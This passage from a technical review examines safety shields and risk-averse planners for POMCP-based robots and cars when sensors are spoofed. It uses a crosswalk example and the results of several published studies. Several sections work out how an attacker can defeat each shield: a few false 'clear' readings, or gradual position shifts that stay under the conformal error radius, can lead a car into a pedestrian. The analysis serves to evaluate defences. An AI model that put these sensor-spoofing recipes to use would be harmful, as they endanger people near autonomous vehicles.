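The next observation matters because the planner looks for the worst beliefs, not the worst states. If that observation doesn't reveal whether there is a pedestrian, each belief still averages the outcomes with and without one, so the danger has less influence on the planner's choice.

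The extra weight can't help if the belief no longer contains the pedestrian. If false readings have removed every "occupied" particle, all outcomes of going are equally good, including the worst 10%. Pariente and Indelman take the root belief as given, so their planners cannot restore the missing state.

Both planners were tested with α = 0.1 on LaserTag, a pursuit game with noisy range sensors, and on a navigation problem where the sensor's accuracy depends on position. The modified planners reduced the risk measure by 17% to 51% compared with the ordinary versions. They were designed to reduce this measure, and the main comparison doesn't report average costs, so it doesn't show how much performance they gave up. None of the tests included false observations. The planners had four seconds for each decision, about forty times as long as Hi-Drive has.

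Rare outcomes are harder to estimate than averages. With the same number of samples, one of Pariente and Indelman's bounds on the estimation error three steps from the end of a plan is about 65 times as large for α = 0.1 as for α = 1. A planner that replans ten times a second may not have time to draw enough samples for reliable estimates.

Risk aversion works better with a belief that allows for a compromised sensor. With the initial probability of compromise at 1%, an ordinary planner goes after two false "clear" readings. But p never falls below 0.0195 in a run of "clear" readings, so a risk-averse planner with a limit of 0.009 keeps braking, provided that the collision counts at the next step. An attacker can still defeat this combination by first letting through one true "occupied" reading, which rules out the compromised state as before. Four false "clear" readings then lower p to 0.0055,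 which is below the limit.

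## Can a safety shield stop a dangerous action when the belief is wrong?

After two false "clear" readings at an occupied crosswalk, the search assigns "go" a value of 6.7 and the car drives into the pedestrian. A shield could still prevent this by removing unsafe actions from the planner's choices, whatever their value. However, the shields described here for POMCP all rely at least partly on the planner's own belief to identify unsafe actions.

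### A shield for POMCP

In *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*, Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) built a shield for a requirement called almost-sure reach-avoid. The robot must reach a goal state with probability one and have zero probability of entering an unsafe state. Because this requirement depends on which states are possible, not how likely they are, the shield uses the belief support, which is the set of states with a probability above zero in the belief.

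A belief support is "winning" if some policy starting from it meets the requirement. Before the robot starts, a logic solver computes a large set of winning supports, called the winning region. While the robot runs, the shield allows an action only if every belief support that could result from the action lies in that region.

In one example, a robot moves on a 6 × 6 grid, and each move has a 20% chance of carrying it one square too far. The robot is in the second or third square of the top row, and the fifth square holds an obstacle. A move east from the third square could overshoot into the obstacle, so the shield forbids "east", even if the robot is probably in the second square.

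Sheng and colleagues attach the shield to POMCP in two ways:

- Prior pruning checks each action once, before the search. It simulates the action from every particle at the root and removes it if the results could fall outside the winning region.
- On-the-fly backtracking repeats the check during the search. Whenever a simulation adds a state to a node, the shield tests the particles collected there, and cuts off the action that led to them if they fail.

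Each method can use a winning region for the whole problem (centralized) or one assembled from smaller parts (factored), giving four variants. The factored version splits the grid into rooms and works backwards from the room with the goal, treating safe ways into an already processed room as goals for its neighbours. It can miss safe routes that double back through an earlier room, so it sometimes forbids actions the centralized version allows.

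The tests used three kinds of grid problem: avoiding obstacles, reaching a target without running out of battery, and crossing a field without sampling dangerous rocks. The table gives averages over 10 runs for the 9 × 9 grids, with search time per step in brackets.

| Problem | Number of states | Unsafe visits without a shield | Return without a shield | Return with factored prior pruning | Return with factored backtracking |
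|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 82 | 1.9 | 974 (0.13 s) | 939 (0.18 s) | 964 (0.28 s) |
| Battery | 470 | 40.0 | 742 (1.19 s) | −260 (1.41 s) | 761 (0.81 s) |
| Rocks | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 (0.87 s) | −119 (1.33 s) | 540 (1.40 s) |

None of the 300 shielded runs entered an unsafe state. The centralized shield couldn't finish computing its winning region within an hour on three of the nine problems, including the largest. Sheng and colleagues call the effect on search time negligible, but some steps took about two and a half times as long as without a shield. Others were faster because the shield had removed branches.

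The loss in returns is larger. Reaching the target earns 1,000, so an average of −260 suggests that few runs, if any, reached it. The requirement sets no deadline for reaching the target, so a robot that wanders safely hasn't violated it yet. Backtracking usually does better than prior pruning because the search no longer bases its values on unsafe futures.

### The crosswalk with a shield

The tests included noisy sensors but no false readings outside the planner's model. At the crosswalk, no reading rules out "occupied", so an exact belief support always contains that state. The shield therefore never permits "go", whether the readings are true or false. No starting belief is winning, because a car that never goes never reaches the other side. The designer would have to drop the requirement to reach the other side and keep only the ban on collisions.

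POMCP's shield checks particles instead of the belief's exact support, so it permits "go" once no particle contains a pedestrian. The table gives the probability of this, assuming that the planner draws its particles independently from the exact belief, that the belief starts at even odds of a pedestrian, and that nobody steps on or off.

| "Clear" readings in a row | Shield permits "go", 100 particles | Shield permits "go", 10,000 particles |
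|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | almost 0 |
| 3 | 58% | almost 0 |
| 4 | 91% | almost 0 |
| 5 | 98% | 18% |
| 6 | over 99% | 74% |

An unshielded car goes after two false readings. With 10,000 particles, the number that Sheng and colleagues drew at the start of each run, the shield usually stops it until the sixth. This protects against a short run of false readings, but the car must also wait for just as many true readings at a clear crosswalk. The shielded car can cross only because its particle set no longer includes a pedestrian, even though the exact belief still allows for one. With the 5% chance of change used earlier, the probability of "occupied" stays above about 0.011, so a set of 10,000 particles practically always contains a pedestrian and the car never goes.

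Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that particles can miss unsafe states, but say that a large enough set restores the guarantee. However, a set large enough for ordinary readings can be too small during an attack. If the observation model assumes perfect readings, a false reading removes the true state from even the exact support, so adding particles would not help.

### Rules that read the belief

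A shield can tolerate some risk if it uses probabilities instead of the belief support. In *Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (Mazzi, Castellini and Farinelli, 2021), a human expert writes the form of a rule and leaves the exact numbers open. In the tiger problem, the agent may open a door only if the probability that the treasure is behind it is at least x, where x must exceed 0.9. A solver then chooses x so that the rule matches as many decisions as possible in recorded runs of the planner.

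The shield applies the rules to the root belief before each search. It allows an action if no rule covers it, or if the belief satisfies the action's rule or is close enough to a belief that does. If no action passes, the agent takes a safe default, such as listening.

Mazzi and colleagues tested the shield on a planner whose exploration constant was set too low. The constant should match the range of possible rewards, which is 110 in the tiger problem. With the constant at 40, the planner stopped trying alternatives too early and often opened a door without enough evidence, and its average return fell from 3.70 to −4.17. The shield changed 647 decisions in 1,000 runs and brought the average return back to 3.70, even though the solver had fitted x to the faulty planner's runs.

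In a second, harder test, a simulated robot chose its speed along a path with an unknown amount of clutter, and the rule covered only the highest speed. With the correct constant of 103, the shield intervened 7 times in 100 runs and raised the average return from 24.7 to 26.0. With a constant of 50, it intervened 171 times, but the return rose only from 0.7 to 1.6, which was not statistically significant. The robot also made bad choices at lower speeds, which the rule didn't cover.

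In both problems the belief was sound and the search was at fault. A false observation can make the belief wrong even when the search works correctly. Suppose a rule allows "go" only if the probability that the crosswalk is clear is at least 0.95. After two false readings the belief in "clear" is 0.970, so the shield approves "go" and the car hits the pedestrian. A limit of 0.99 should delay the car until the third false reading, but the shield's tolerance for nearby beliefs can remove this delay. With the tolerance that Mazzi and colleagues used, the shield accepts a belief of 0.970 because it is close enough to a stored belief of 0.99.

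### Pruning dangerous branches

Rules of this kind check only the current belief. In *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2024) present a planner, based on PFT-DPW, that applies a safety limit to every belief in the search tree. They call this limit a probabilistic constraint to distinguish it from the more common chance constraint, which limits the risk from the possible true states.

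1. It simulates an action and calculates the probability that the robot is safe, once after the movement and again after the simulated observation.
2. If either probability is below a limit δ, it deletes the action from the tree.
3. It subtracts the deleted action's returns from the averages higher up, so that they no longer include an action the robot will not take.

The tree therefore contains only permitted actions whenever the search stops. Earlier methods for continuous problems satisfy an average limit only after the search has converged, and a robot with little time can't wait for that. In a navigation problem with a cliff and a pit, and only 15 simulations per decision, an earlier method crashed in 16 of 70 runs and the new planner in none. The new planner earned a lower average reward there (−115, against −76 for the earlier method), although the abstract says it constantly finds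 better actions.

In a test where a robot pushes a puck, δ strongly affected the result. With δ = 1, all 20 runs were safe but the puck never reached its goal. With δ = 0.7, the puck reached its goal in 16 runs, but only 14 runs were safe.

Zhitnikov and Indelman write that an action counts as dangerous if it is "believed to be dangerous", so at the crosswalk a wrong belief can let the car go when a pedestrian is there. With δ = 0.95, the car may go when p is at most 0.05, which an attacker can achieve with two false readings. With δ = 0.99, the attacker needs three. With δ = 1, the constraint forbids "go" as long as any particle contains a pedestrian, as the support-based shield does.

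### Regions around moving pedestrians

Most of these shields deal with fixed obstacles. *Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Sheng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) extended POMCP's shield to crowds of moving pedestrians. A neural network predicts where each pedestrian will be over the next few steps. The method draws a circle around each predicted position, with a radius based on the network's recent errors.

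At each step t, the method compares the pedestrian's measured position Xₜ with the position X̂ that the network predicted for this moment τ steps earlier. The error is

βₜ = ‖Xₜ − X̂‖

The method keeps the last K errors and sorts them. The radius C is the error at position (K + 1)(1 − λ), rounded up. The setting λ starts near the permitted failure rate δ and changes after each step:

λ ← λ + α(δ − miss)

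Here "miss" is 1 if the last error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise, and α is a small learning rate. A miss lowers λ and can enlarge the radius, while a run of accurate predictions can shrink the radius.

In the worked example, K is 30, δ is 0.05 and α is 0.0008, so the radius is the largest of the last 30 errors. The radius is 0.736 grid cells for predictions one step ahead and 1.329 cells for two steps ahead. It would take about 375 accurate predictions in a row for λ to rise enough to select the second-largest error.

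The shield also requires a buffer, 2 cells in this example, so the robot must stay at least 3.329 cells from the position predicted for two steps ahead. From cell (17, 5), the robot can move east to (18, 5). If the search then simulates a move north to (18, 7), the robot is only about 2.74 cells from the predicted position, so the shield removes "north" from that branch. Because the shield works backwards from the last predicted step, it also rejects actions that are safe now but leave no safe action afterwards. It imposes no limits beyond the prediction horizon, which is three steps in the experiments.

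Sheng and colleagues ran the robot in grid worlds with 35 to 200 pedestrians, whose paths came from recordings of real crowds. Each figure below is the share of time the robot stayed outside the half-cell buffer, across 100 runs at each of three crowd sizes.

| Recording | No shield | Shield without error circles | Shield with error circles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETH | 87–89% | 94–95% | 97–98% |
| Hotel | 92–94% | 96–97% | 98–99% |
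| GC | 90–91% | 93–94% | 95–96% |

Planning took 0.35 seconds per step with the full shield and 0.28 without one. In GC, the most crowded scene, the trip took 71 to 74 seconds instead of about 40.

The full shield met the 95% target in every setting, but that target is an average over time. In GC, the average closest distance to a pedestrian was 0.24 to 0.28 cells, about half the buffer, so many runs must have entered the buffer at some point. A car could likewise keep its distance for 95% of a drive and still hit someone during the rest.

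The method also assumes that the robot observes every pedestrian's position exactly. The circles cover the difference between predicted and measured positions, not between measured and real ones. Different false observations therefore have very different effects:

- A steady shift leaves the errors unchanged, because the network predicts the shifted path as well as it would the real one. If every measured position is 3 cells too far from the robot, the circle keeps its normal size in the wrong place, and the robot can run into the pedestrian without breaking the limit.
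- A gradual shift can stay below the recorded errors. In the worked example the latest error was 0.068 cells. If that is typical, an attacker could add 0.2 cells at every step without exceeding the radius of 0.736. After 15 steps, the measured position would be 3 cells off.
- A sudden jump enlarges the circle. One frame that misplaces the pedestrian by 5 cells adds an error of about 5, which stays in the record for 30 steps. The shield then keeps the robot about 7 cells from the predicted position, so an attacker could stop it with one false frame every 30 steps.
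- A hidden pedestrian has no measured position and therefore no circle.

Random sensor noise is the easier case, because it enters the error record and widens the circles.

### A shield with its own sensor

A shield can rely on a separate sensor instead of the planner's belief. If the attacker can't reach that sensor, the shield can stay correct even when the belief is wrong.

Suppose the attacker makes one sensor at an occupied crosswalk report "clear" every time, while a second sensor is right 85% of the time. A planner that combines the two treats conflicting readings as cancelling out, so p stays at 0.5 until the second sensor makes a mistake, which takes 6.7 rounds on average. Both sensors then report "clear", p falls to 0.030, and the car goes.

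Now suppose the second sensor feeds only a shield, which keeps its own belief and permits "go" only if its p is below 1/11. Starting from even odds, the shield needs two more "clear" readings than "occupied" ones to permit "go". The sensor is right 85% of the time, so the chance that this ever happens while the pedestrian stays there is (0.15 / 0.85)², or about 3%. The separation helps because false readings from the first sensor can no longer cancel true ones from the second.

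The shield needs a memory of past readings to do this. If it used only the latest reading, it would have a 15% chance of wrongly permitting "go" at each decision, and about an 80% chance of doing so at least once in ten decisions. The calculation also assumes that the two sensors' errors are independent. An attacker who only wants to stop the car can now target either sensor.

None of the four shielding studies tests this arrangement. Their shields use the planner's particles or belief, and the shield for moving pedestrians also uses measured positions, which it treats as exact. The closest evidence is the GPS rule that kept the driving agent TCP in its lane under attack, but that was a fixed rule in a learned agent, not a shield on a POMDP planner.

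### Certifying a policy from the true state

In *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022) avoid the problem of a wrong belief by starting from the true state. They test a learned driving policy in advance and calculate how large an attack on its camera images the policy can withstand. One neural network estimates the positions of other vehicles from the image, and another chooses an action from those positions.

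1. The test starts from a known true state, with a small limit ε on how much the attacker may change each pixel.
2. At each step, it calculates a set of actions that includes every one the attacker could cause within that limit.
3. It follows each of these actions in a simulation of the real road.
4. If no branch reaches an unsafe state, it raises ε and repeats. The largest ε that passes is the certificate.

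Unlike POMCP's tree, this tree starts from the true state and lets the attacker choose any permitted observation, so the guarantee covers false observations.

The guarantee holds only if the road and the camera behave deterministically, the tester can simulate the result of any action, and the policy uses only the latest image. Wu and colleagues say it would be straightforward to extend the method to a short history of images. They certified safety over 5, 10 or 15 steps in three simple highway scenarios, and trained policies against changes in pixel brightness of up to 1, 2 or 3 levels on a 255-level scale. Policies with no special training, or with standard training against attacks, received no meaningful certificate. Combining two training methods gave the best balance between driving reward and certified safety.

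At the crosswalk, a certificate for such small changes could show that a slight change to the image can't turn "occupied" into "clear". It doesn't cover a printed pattern or a pedestrian missing from the data. If the attacker can still flip the reading, a policy that acts on the latest reading will choose to go, and the test returns a certificate of zero.

The method can't be applied directly to POMCP either, because step 2 relies on bounds on a neural network's outputs, and those bounds don't apply to POMCP's random search. A tester would need another way to find every action that a sequence of false readings could cause.
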